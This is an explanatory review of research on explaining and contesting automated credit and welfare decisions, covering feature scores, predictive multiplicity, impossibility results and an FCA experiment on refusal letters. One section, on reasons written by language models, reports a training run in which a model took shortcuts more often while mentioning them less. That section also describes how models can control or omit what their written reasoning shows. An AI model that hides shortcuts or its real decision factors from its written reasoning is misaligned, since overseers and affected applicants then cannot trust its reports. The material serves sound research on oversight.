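A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument from these to the decision. The refused loan applicant might learn that the credit file records a missed payment on a particular date, that the lender's policy counts missed payments from the past three years, and that the policy rules out a loan when such an applicant also spends 45% of income on debt. The applicant could dispute each step by arguing that the payment arrived on time, that the entry is too old, or that the policy is unlawful,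 whereas a feature score of −0.13 offers much less to dispute.

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) similarly argues that transparency must be linked to justification, though it accepts that explanations can help auditors. Górski goes further, reading EU law as already requiring a justification. But the evidence in Górski's paper mainly shows that technical explanations confuse people. The paper does not test whether applicants who receive justifications contest decisions more successfully.

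### Three ways to judge a refusal

An applicant who disputes a refusal also needs to know what should make the lender change its mind. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, answer this by holding the lender to its own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts some risk of error when it chooses a threshold, *τ*. They distinguish three decisions about the same person:

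| Decision | What it depends on | Approve if |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether this person will in fact repay | *y* = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | The true chance of repayment, given this person's true data | *p*(*x*) > *τ* |
| Actual | The model's estimate, given the data on file | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* |

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one either because the model's estimate *p̂* is wrong or because the recorded data *x̃* differ from the true data *x*. Suppose the loan model's estimates are right, but the lender recorded the missed payment in error. The actual decision is a refusal, based on a repayment probability of 0.66, but the epistemically correct decision is an approval, because the probability given the true data is 0.84. Nobody can yet know the normatively correct decision, because about 16 in 100 people with that true data will default.

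These definitions exclude ethical objections to the lender's values, such as an applicant's view that a threshold of 0.80 is too strict or that the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most disputes never reach a court, and that a lender committed to its own principles should accept an argument based on those principles.

They then rank what an applicant might be able to show, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

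| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person will repay | Facts the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true data | Wrong inputs, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this person or someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound rule of thumb |
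| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this person or someone similar | LIME, with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the first two levels justify reversing the decision.

### Why an explanation shows only a nearby error

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. They expect similar applicants to get the same decision, and they do not expect asking for a larger loan to improve anyone's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that the tree would have approved a request for 1,382.

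This breaks both rules, so the applicant could reasonably conclude that the model had made a mistake. But the counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake was the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The example comes from a tree that the researchers allowed to overfit its training data. It classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%, so lenders' models may rarely make such mistakes.

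LIME gives even weaker grounds for contesting a decision, because it describes the model's estimates, and a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. In an artificial example, the true chance of repayment rises with an input, but near one applicant the model's estimate falls as the input rises. The applicant's true chance is 0.6, the model's estimate is 0.8 and the threshold for approval is 0.5. LIME correctly shows the estimate moving in the wrong direction, yet the model rightly approves this applicant and everyone nearby. Freiesleben and colleagues think that a counterfactual version of Shapley values would not reliably reveal even nearby inaccuracies, because it relies heavily on predictions for people unlike the applicant.

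An if-then rule from Anchors can conflict with a belief that certain facts are enough to justify approval. In the German data, a simpler tree refused loans to everyone with a low checking balance and a loan term above 31.5 months. The researchers compared this with a rule that people with a certain savings status should get loans of that length. Ten people in the training data met both sets of conditions, so if the savings rule is sound, the tree is wrong about them.

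Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, proves only that there is an error somewhere nearby. That seems too pessimistic when an applicant meets the conditions of the savings rule, because if the rule is sound, the refusal itself was wrong. However, the applicant could argue this from the rule and a savings statement, without seeing the output of Anchors.

### Equally good models that disagree

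Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts the process. Models trained with different seeds can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the evidence gives a lender no reason to prefer one such model to another, and they derive a minimum risk of error:

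*chance of a wrong decision* ≥ min(*share of models that approve*, *share of models that refuse*)

Suppose that 70 of 100 equally good models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are wrong. A lender that picks one of these models at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant.

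This minimum can never exceed 50%, so disagreement alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement is better suited to starting a review. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough information to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. A 70–30 split would normally meet only the triggering standard.

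Agreement among the models proves little either, because the calculation assumes that the recorded data are correct. If all 100 models use the same false record of a missed payment, all 100 may refuse. Testing only a few models also tends to understate disagreement. Two models drawn at random from the same population would give an estimated minimum of 21% on average, instead of 30%.

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each applicant how decisions split among models drawn at random and without regard to that applicant's data. They do not estimate how often credit models disagree, and they acknowledge that training many models to the same fairness and accountability standards could be a significant burden.

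### Wrong data and ignored facts

The loan applicant can contest the decision much more effectively by correcting the data. The feature scores rank the missed payment first, but they would be the same if a clerk had recorded it by mistake. A bank statement could show that the payment arrived on time. The corrected prediction would then be 0.84, and the applicant would qualify under the lender's own threshold.

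This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it has true data. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender who denied this would be questioning the model it relies on.

People cannot see many of these errors themselves. Applicants know what they typed into a form, but they may not know that their credit history contains a duplicate entry or that a court record belongs to someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data used about them and, like Huang and Grote, would allow them a limited number of queries. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes letting people use the query results as evidence in an appeal, and adds that an applicant refused a loan would need to compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

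Sometimes the data are accurate but leave out a decisive fact. A student accused of cheating can show a professor handwritten notes or a version history, which an automated system with fixed inputs would ignore. Or suppose a model correctly predicts that 66 of 100 loan applicants with 45% debt and one missed payment would repay. If 20 of the 100 missed the payment only because their bank's systems failed, and 18 of those 20 would repay, their chance of repayment is 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the other 80. By the lender's own standard, an applicant who can prove the bank failure should get the loan, even though 0.66 was the right estimate without that fact.

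Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that additional facts do not increase the average number of wrong decisions an ideal model makes. The proof counts all errors equally, so it applies only to a threshold of 0.5. For the lender's threshold of 0.80, the result holds if one wrong approval counts as much as four wrong refusals, which is the trade-off this threshold implies.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes bank failures, so the applicant has to argue that the failure matters and how much. Applicants also have an incentive to mention only the facts that help them. The scheme works best when both sides want an accurate decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate otherwise. They acknowledge that answering every submission could be costly, but suggest that a lender that cannot support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision.

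### Justifying the whole system to the public

Some objections concern the system as a whole rather than one person's data. When the UK government cancelled A-level exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, it assigned grades with an algorithm that relied partly on each school's past results. The algorithm broke no law, but almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations would have encouraged those students to work even harder to improve their school grades or ranking, when the problem was how the system distributed grades.

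Pamuk therefore argues that governments owe the public a system-level justification. Officials would have to defend what the system optimises, how its designers traded one kind of error against another, and who gains and loses. The public would judge those choices by political standards such as fairness, through legislatures, public hearings, the media and protests. In the A-levels case, the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk argues that the government's explanations triggered the protests, but students could also compare their grades, so the results alone might have been enough to trigger them.

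Publishing technical details does not replace such a justification. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of the data and methodology behind a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. According to Pamuk, county officials never justified their goals in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

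Pamuk's argument concerns governments, which answer to voters, unlike private lenders. A supervisor could still ask the lender why it set the threshold at 0.80 and which groups that disadvantages. The answer would do little to help the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment, because that applicant needs the lender to correct the entry.

### What people say they need

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes short-term. Each read a mock letter from their own city stating that they had rented out their property illegally and could face a penalty, up to €21,750 in the Amsterdam version. The scenario used a fraud detection system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. Participants then saw a list of SHAP-style feature scores, with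 +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported them was anonymous.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the list did not show why. They needed to work out whether they had broken the rules, had a licence that the city had overlooked, or had never rented out the property. One participant asked for "the things I have actually missed" instead of numbers. None of the list's seven entries was direct evidence that anyone had rented the property, and noticing this could have helped an innocent owner.

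Some participants wanted to challenge the system itself, but only if they had never rented out the property, because it would be hard to prove that they hadn't. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no use for information about how the system worked, whereas those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question how its developers had built it. Many wanted help from an independent third party, and some thought that affected people should organise to compare cases and find patterns of error. Many also objected to having to prove their innocence. The participants were reacting to an imaginary letter, and 13 of the 21 had a background in computer science, engineering or law, so other people facing a real penalty might need more help.

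*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation about how to advise a fictional welfare recipient whom a French benefits agency's model had flagged for fraud. The interviews distinguished descriptive explainability (how the system works technically) from normative explainability (the reasons and norms behind its decisions and use). One expert thought that the recipient "doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators were biased against people like her and she could hardly change them. When an agency has followed its own rules, there may be no error to contest in a single case. Several experts therefore saw more promise in collective action against patterns of decisions, such as class actions.

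### Invented justifications and missed errors

Separating justification from discovery could let a lender invent reasons afterwards, because the reasons do not have to describe how the model reached its output. The lender could tell the refused applicant that spending 45% of income on debt is incompatible with responsible lending. This sounds like a justification because it cites a fact and a norm, but the lender approves people who spend the same share of income on debt and have not missed a payment. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, but acknowledges that the models might present false information as fact. The proposed safeguard, a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge of the system, is still a plan for future research.

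Judges can also rationalise their decisions, but a higher court can examine their reasons on appeal. To test a lender's reasons in a similar way, an applicant needs to know how the lender treats other people. Querying the model once about an applicant with 45% debt and no missed payment would show that the debt alone did not justify the refusal. Checking a justification therefore requires some faithful information about the model.

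Explanations can also help people start a challenge, even if they cannot settle it, for instance by showing an applicant which entry in a long credit file to check first. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that evidence of a nearby error can be a starting point, and an expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues said that "contesting presupposes understanding". Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that contestation becomes arbitrary without explainability, although they accept that people can sometimes challenge a system based on the pattern of its outcomes. Schmude and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations alone did not prompt people to question the decision process, and another in which counterfactuals did.

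A ranked list of reasons can also distract people from an error. In the loan example, debt is ranked second. If the applicant actually spends only 20% of their income on debt, correcting that figure would reverse the refusal. An applicant who checked only the first reason would miss the mistake, unless the lender had sent the whole file with the scores.

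## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

The order of the reasons on such a list depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the reference applicant also spends 45% of income on debt but has no missed payments, debt scores 0 and the missed payment accounts for the whole fall from 0.84 to 0.66. Three possible comparisons give three different lists:

| Reference applicant | Reference prediction | Score for debt | Score for missed payment | Reasons, in order |
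|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% debt, no missed payments | 0.88 | −0.09 | −0.13 | Missed payment, debt |
| 45% debt, no missed payments | 0.84 | 0 | −0.18 | Missed payment |
| 20% debt, one missed payment | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0 | Debt |

The scores in each row add up exactly to the gap between the two predictions, and none of these answers is an error. They differ because the rows compare this applicant with different people who did better, such as someone with equal debt and a clean record, or someone with the same record and less debt.

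The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on the comparison used. A notice that gives the main reason without the comparison leaves out information the customer needs to interpret that reason.

### Methods that disagree about the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists how often explanation methods contradict each other. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the explanations had different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the numbers differed, since LIME produces coefficients and SHAP produces shares of a prediction. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a loan denial disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against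 it.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods in pairs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which have 20 inputs instead of seven. When data scientists and researchers had to resolve such conflicts, in 86% of their responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

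*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in a credit risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the agreement in order was too weak to rule out chance. These rankings describe the whole model, so they do not show how often individual applicants would get conflicting reasons. The paper also warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result would not represent a consensus.

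A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested whether sorting age into bands, instead of entering it as a number, affects explanations. The overall feature rankings barely changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 between the two versions. Rerunning LIME on the same case with different random samples changed its rankings more (a correlation of 0.944). But with three bands, age itself moved by at least one place in 80% of SHAP explanations. If age was near the cut-off, this could move it on or off the list of reasons given to a customer.

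Retraining the model changes its explanations more when two inputs measure nearly the same thing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, a perimeter and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48% of the time. Lenders' data contains similar pairs, such as the number of overdue accounts and the total amount past due. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest inputs in Taiwanese credit card data tended to keep their ranks across models, while those in the middle often did not. It cautions lenders against relying on inputs with unstable ranks when they explain a refusal.

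Instability after retraining doesn't prove that any explanation was unfaithful, because each of the 50 models may have relied on the two measurements to a different degree. But a customer would take "your overdue accounts" as a fact about their finances, even though training with a different random seed would have put something else first.

### Different models with the same scores

Even if the lender keeps to one method, one reference applicant and one model, the scores leave a lot open. Here is a second model that gives the refused applicant exactly the same scores as the loan model, −0.09 for debt and −0.13 for the missed payment:

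| Applicant | Loan model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% debt, no missed payments (the reference) | 0.88, approve | 0.88, approve |
| 45% debt, no missed payments | 0.84, approve | 0.79, refuse |
| 20% debt, one missed payment | 0.80, approve | 0.75, refuse |
| 45% debt, one missed payment (the applicant) | 0.66, refuse | 0.66, refuse |

Correcting a false record of a missed payment would lead to approval under the loan model, but the lender would still refuse under the second model. An applicant who sees only the scores cannot tell which model the lender uses.

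Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. It covers SHAP and every other method whose scores are both complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for a comparison group, which is a version of Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy. Scores are linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

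The proof needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison group includes people outside the range the applicant is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of models, which can combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bent-line shapes further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a model uses only one input, debt. Completeness requires the score for debt to equal the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction, say 0.66 − 0.80 = −0.14. This score is the same whether the prediction rises or falls as debt increases past 45%. A developer could make the curve slope either way near that point and restore the average by adjusting the curve elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

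They draw the consequence for someone who uses the scores to decide between two claims, such as "more debt raises the prediction" and "more debt lowers it". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any way of reading the scores:

*specificity* + *sensitivity* ≤ 1

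Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and it holds only because so many models remain possible. Someone who knew that the model was linear could read the direction correctly from the scores. The theorem also does not cover the loan table, whose inputs each take only two values, although the second model shows a milder version of the problem.

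Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tables of data, one of them on credit approvals, and three sets of images. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then checked whether the scores had predicted the direction of the change, and whether they had identified the inputs to which the network was sensitive. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods based only on the neighbourhood of a case did much better on some of the tables, but there was no way to know in advance when they would. The experiments are good evidence about small neural networks, but they did not include the boosted trees that many lenders use.

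Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether the output ever changes by at least *ε* when an input moves by up to *δ*, a user can try *n* random values in that range. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit of input, the chance of detecting a change is:

*sensitivity* = 1 − (1 − 2*ε* ÷ (*L* × *δ*))*ⁿ*

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. When ten inputs vary together, a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for a computer. An applicant with one question, such as whether 20% debt would be low enough, needs only one run.

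*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of inputs is correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. This further supports grouping related inputs, as Nair and colleagues did to avoid repeating the same reason.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for less than Bilodeau and colleagues do. They want to know whether an explanation reveals anything at all about how the model treats other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Their test works as follows:

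1. Start with every model that the recipient considers possible.
2. Discard the models that would give this applicant a different prediction.
3. Discard the models that would give this applicant a different explanation.
4. Draw a random group of other people and list the combinations of predictions that the remaining models could give them.

The explanation is informative if, with some probability, step 3 has shortened that list. The scores in the loan example are informative. The prediction alone leaves the two middle rows of the table open, while the scores imply that the prediction for high debt alone is 0.04 higher than the prediction for a missed payment alone. Those two predictions could still be 0.84 and 0.80, or 0.79 and 0.75, so an informative explanation may not answer the question the applicant cares about.

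Many common explanations fail even this modest test when the recipient knows little about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Anchors rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Counterfactual found by ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth, or how fast the output can change and the counterfactual's own score |
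| Gradient (the model's slope at the applicant's data) | Any differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |

SHAP fails for deep trees because exact scores depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for people, real or hypothetical, who share at least one exact value with the applicant. When inputs are continuous, such as income to the penny, hardly anyone shares a value with the applicant. A deep enough tree could therefore make any predictions for people who share none, while the applicant's scores stayed the same. No finite number of further explanations would change this.

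The same result holds for additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though people can read such models. One applicant's scores show only one point on each curve. A lender could avoid the problem by publishing the full curves, which supports Rudin's view that people need to see the model.

An Anchors rule without exceptions is informative even for deep trees, because everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest is also informative for them, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the applicant's decision. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. A guaranteed limit on changes in the model's predictions can make up for this. Suppose a counterfactual applicant gets 0.84, and the lender guarantees that predictions never change by more than 0.01 per percentage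 point of debt. Anyone who differs from that applicant only in debt, by at most four points, will then get at least 0.80 and be approved.

The negative results can apply even to real models, which always have some maximum depth, because the customer doesn't know the depth and knowing it may not help much. In the proof for trees, the restriction is certain to appear only when the number of people exceeds 2 to the power of the depth, which is 16 for a depth of 4 and more than a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues also count only conclusions that follow with certainty, and they leave open what a recipient could learn about models that are merely likely. They describe being informative as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

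These results apply to honest lenders, but studies reviewed by Günther and colleagues found that someone can deliberately build a model whose explanations look innocent.

### When borrowers change

SHAP usually compares an applicant with a whole population, so an applicant's scores can change because other people's circumstances do. In the common version of SHAP, a score against a population is the average of the scores against each of its members. Suppose that 30 in every 100 of the lender's customers, all with ordinary debt, miss their first payment during a recession. The loan model stays the same, and so does the refused applicant:

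| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with 20% debt, no missed payments | 70% | 40% |
| Customers with 45% debt, no missed payments | 10% | 10% |
| Customers with 20% debt, one missed payment | 10% | 40% |
| Customers with 45% debt, one missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| Average prediction | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| Refused applicant's score for debt | −0.077 | −0.092 |
| Refused applicant's score for missed payment | −0.109 | −0.070 |

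The main reason has changed from the missed payment to the debt. Missed payments have become more common, so this one now distinguishes the applicant less from other customers. Both lists are correct, but an applicant who received the first and reapplied after the recession could reasonably think the lender had changed its rules.

Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, measured how SHAP rankings changed in lending data for 2015 to 2024, which included a simulated recession. The default rate rose from about 15% to more than 23%. Each year's model was a set of boosted trees, trained on all the earlier years. Between consecutive years, the study found:

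- **Cosine similarity of 0.991 to 0.998.** The overall pattern of importance hardly changed. This measure depends mostly on the few largest scores.
- **Kendall correlation of 0.758 to 0.912.** Ignoring ties, between 4% and 12% of pairs of inputs swapped order.
- **Top-ten overlap of 0.818 to 1.** At worst, one of the ten most important inputs dropped out and another replaced it.

Income and employment status became more important in the downturn, and credit score became less so. Shivogo retrained the model every year, so the figures combine changes in the model with changes in the population. They are also averages, so the reasons for one person's decision could change more or less.

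Comparing applicants with recent borrowers stabilised the rankings more consistently than the other remedies Shivogo tried. But stable rankings are not necessarily faithful to the model. If a retrained model really relies more on employment status, a faithful explanation has to change with it. Another remedy uses a simple model to smooth out sudden changes in the scores, which could hide a real change from the people who most need to notice it.

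### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that makes a decision can also write out its reasons. The model generates these reasons as text, and they can omit something that affected the decision, even though they read like an account of how the model decided.

A training run at Google showed how training can widen the gap between a model's explanation and what it actually did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which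 the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

The run was small, did not contribute to any released model, and did not involve decisions about people, but a lender could easily make the same mistake. Penalising a language model for mentioning applicants' postcodes might teach it to leave them out of its written reasons while still using them in its decisions. Those reasons would then look better to a compliance officer even though they were less faithful.

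Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of what drove a decision, though it does not show that the model hides its reasons.

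A lender can test whether the written reasons omit anything by examining which inputs affect the model's decisions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used SHAP to examine three language models that judged loans without special training. Their most important inputs, including the loan's grade and the borrower's income, largely matched those of a boosted-tree model, but two of them gave relatively more weight to categories such as the loan's purpose and home ownership. A lender could check whether the written reasons ever mention those categories. Because SHAP has the limits described above, a lender could also test the model more directly by changing one fact in an application, running the model again several times, and seeing whether the decision changes. If removing the missed payment regularly turns a refusal into an approval, but the reasons for the refusal mention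 only debt, the reasons are incomplete.

### The case for fixed settings

Defenders of feature scores reply that much of the reported disagreement between methods is expected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two methods compute different quantities, "it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement is evidence of a fault only if the methods explain the same output, use the same comparison and fill in missing inputs in the same way. The paper recommends checking these settings first, because one method may explain a probability and the other log odds, or one may treat a group of inputs as a single input.

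On this view, a lender should fix the settings in advance and disclose them. These include the model version, the output, the comparison group, the grouping of inputs and the rule for missing values. A notice could then read, "Compared with an applicant who has the same debt and no missed payments, your missed payment lowered the prediction by 0.18." The applicant can understand what this claim covers, and a supervisor can check it by running the model twice.

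This reply deals well with the three sets of scores for the refused applicant, and under it scores remain useful for some purposes, such as a validator's checks on a whole model. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can help people explore data and find faults, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

Disclosing the comparison doesn't ensure that it helps the applicant. A lender could openly compare every refused applicant with someone who has equal debt, and debt would never appear as a reason. The result that Bilodeau and colleagues proved also still applies when the comparison is fixed, because it holds for any comparison group that meets their first assumption. If the applicant asks whether paying off debt would help, the lender should run the model with 20% debt and report the prediction of 0.80.

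## Whether affected people understand decisions better and find errors

An exact explanation of a model's decision helps only applicants who understand it, and those who want to contest a refusal also have to notice what is wrong with the decision. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people notice errors. The experiment, run for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, involved 8,860 UK adults from an online panel.

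### Five credit decisions, four explanations

Belton and colleagues trained a decision tree on the FCA's credit file data to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They then wrote five applications for a credit card:

| Case | Applicant | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | No debt collections or late payments, income £40,000 | Accept | None |
| Correct refusal | Four debt collections, one late payment, income £21,117 | Reject | None |
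| Wrong data | No debt collections, but the lender's data show one | Reject | False entry |
| One input only | One debt collection, income £180,000, using 11% of credit limit | Reject | The tree looked only at the debt collection |
| Ignored income | One late payment, income £280,000, using 80% of credit limit | Reject | The tree never considered income |

Participants saw each applicant's profile, which they had to treat as their own and assume was true, and then a letter from the lender. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they did not know. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

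Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the letter:

- The data list contained all six inputs available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each entry. A note warned that the algorithm did not always consider all of them.
- The importance list contained only the inputs that the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
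- The combined list added the averages and sources to the importance list.
- The combined list with the rule also stated the tree's logic, for example that more than 0.5 debt collections in 24 months meant rejection.

In the wrong-data and one-input cases, the importance list had only one row, because the decision tree rejected anyone with a debt collection without checking any other input. Everyone could still see the other inputs in the applicant's profile.

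### Which errors people caught

The data list served as the comparison group. The table gives the share of its readers who judged each case correctly, and the difference in percentage points for the other three groups:

| Case | Data list | Importance list | Combined list | Combined list with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
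| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One input only | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

When the decision was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When the tree's logic was flawed, people who had read about that logic were much less likely to object to it. The two combined lists differed only in the rule, and adding it cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% in the one-input case and from 36% to 31% in the ignored-income case.

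The result was reversed for the false entry, which readers of the data list challenged slightly less often than readers of the importance list or the combined list. The 2-point gap is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it is smaller than the 5 points the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful difference when planning the experiment.

The gap looks more important once people have to say what is wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports which reason participants picked after challenging a decision. In the wrong-data case, 69% of challengers with the data list and 80% with the importance list picked incorrect data. As a share of all participants in each group, about 64% and 76% both challenged the decision and picked that reason, a gap of 12 points. The lender warned in its letter that it would reconsider only for a valid reason, so it might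 not have reconsidered if an applicant gave the wrong one. In the ignored-income case, the same calculation gives 31% for the data list and 16% for the importance list.

The data list's overall lead also depends on the choice of cases. Two of the three wrong refusals came from flawed logic and one from a false entry. If false entries caused more than about 80% of a lender's wrong refusals, and the two logic errors were equally common, the importance list would produce more successful challenges than the data list. A lender would need to know how common each type of error is in its own decisions before choosing between the lists.

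### More confident, and worse at judging

Readers of the data list were the least satisfied. Only 62% agreed that they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups. Readers of the combined list with the rule were the most likely to agree, but also made the most mistakes. Among readers of the data list, 72% said they would feel confident disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups.

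That question measures willingness to object more than confidence in one's own accuracy, and a person could reasonably be ready to object but rarely see a need to. The comparison is also between groups, so it does not show that the most confident individuals judged worst. But if a lender had chosen its letter by asking customers whether they had enough information, it would have picked the version that made them worst at spotting errors.

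Results were more mixed on three comprehension questions about the correct refusal. Participants first had to say how the lender used the algorithm. The right answer was that the lender used it to compare the applicant with similar people and flag high-risk cases for manual review. Only 46% of people with the data list got this right, and only about 34% of those who also saw the rule, although every letter said that the tool did not make decisions on its own. The rule ended with the words "then Reject the application", which may have suggested that the tool made the decision itself.

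Another question tested whether people knew which way an input affected the decision. About 86% of readers of the data list answered correctly, and the other groups were within 2 percentage points of that. This result is hard to interpret because Belton and colleagues say the question was about debt collections, but the one in the FCA's annex is about annual income.

The last question was which change would be most likely to get the application accepted. Of the people with the data list, 67% chose the correct answer, fewer debt collections, compared with 83% to 85% of the others. Belton and colleagues expected this gap because the data list did not show which inputs mattered. Still, the importance list made people better at identifying what to change but worse at recognising that the refusal rested on bad logic. People may therefore need one kind of letter to learn how to get accepted and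 another to contest a refusal.

### Two hypotheses and a test

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the pattern, which their experiment was not designed to test. The first, salience of errors, is that a false entry is easier to see among fewer entries. The second, confirmatory information, is that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense.

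Salience might explain the wrong-data case, where the importance list had one row and the data list had six, but it cannot explain why people with the shorter list were worse at challenging flawed logic. Confirmatory information can explain that result. The effect of the rule supports this explanation, because adding the rule did not change the number of rows.

A simpler possible explanation is that the shorter lists left out the applicant's income, which was the best evidence against the refusal in both flawed-logic cases. The data list showed the income of £280,000 next to an average of £43,166, whereas other participants had to look back at the profile and work out for themselves that the figure was unusual. In the experiment, leaving out the income and revealing the logic always went together, so either could have caused the worse results.

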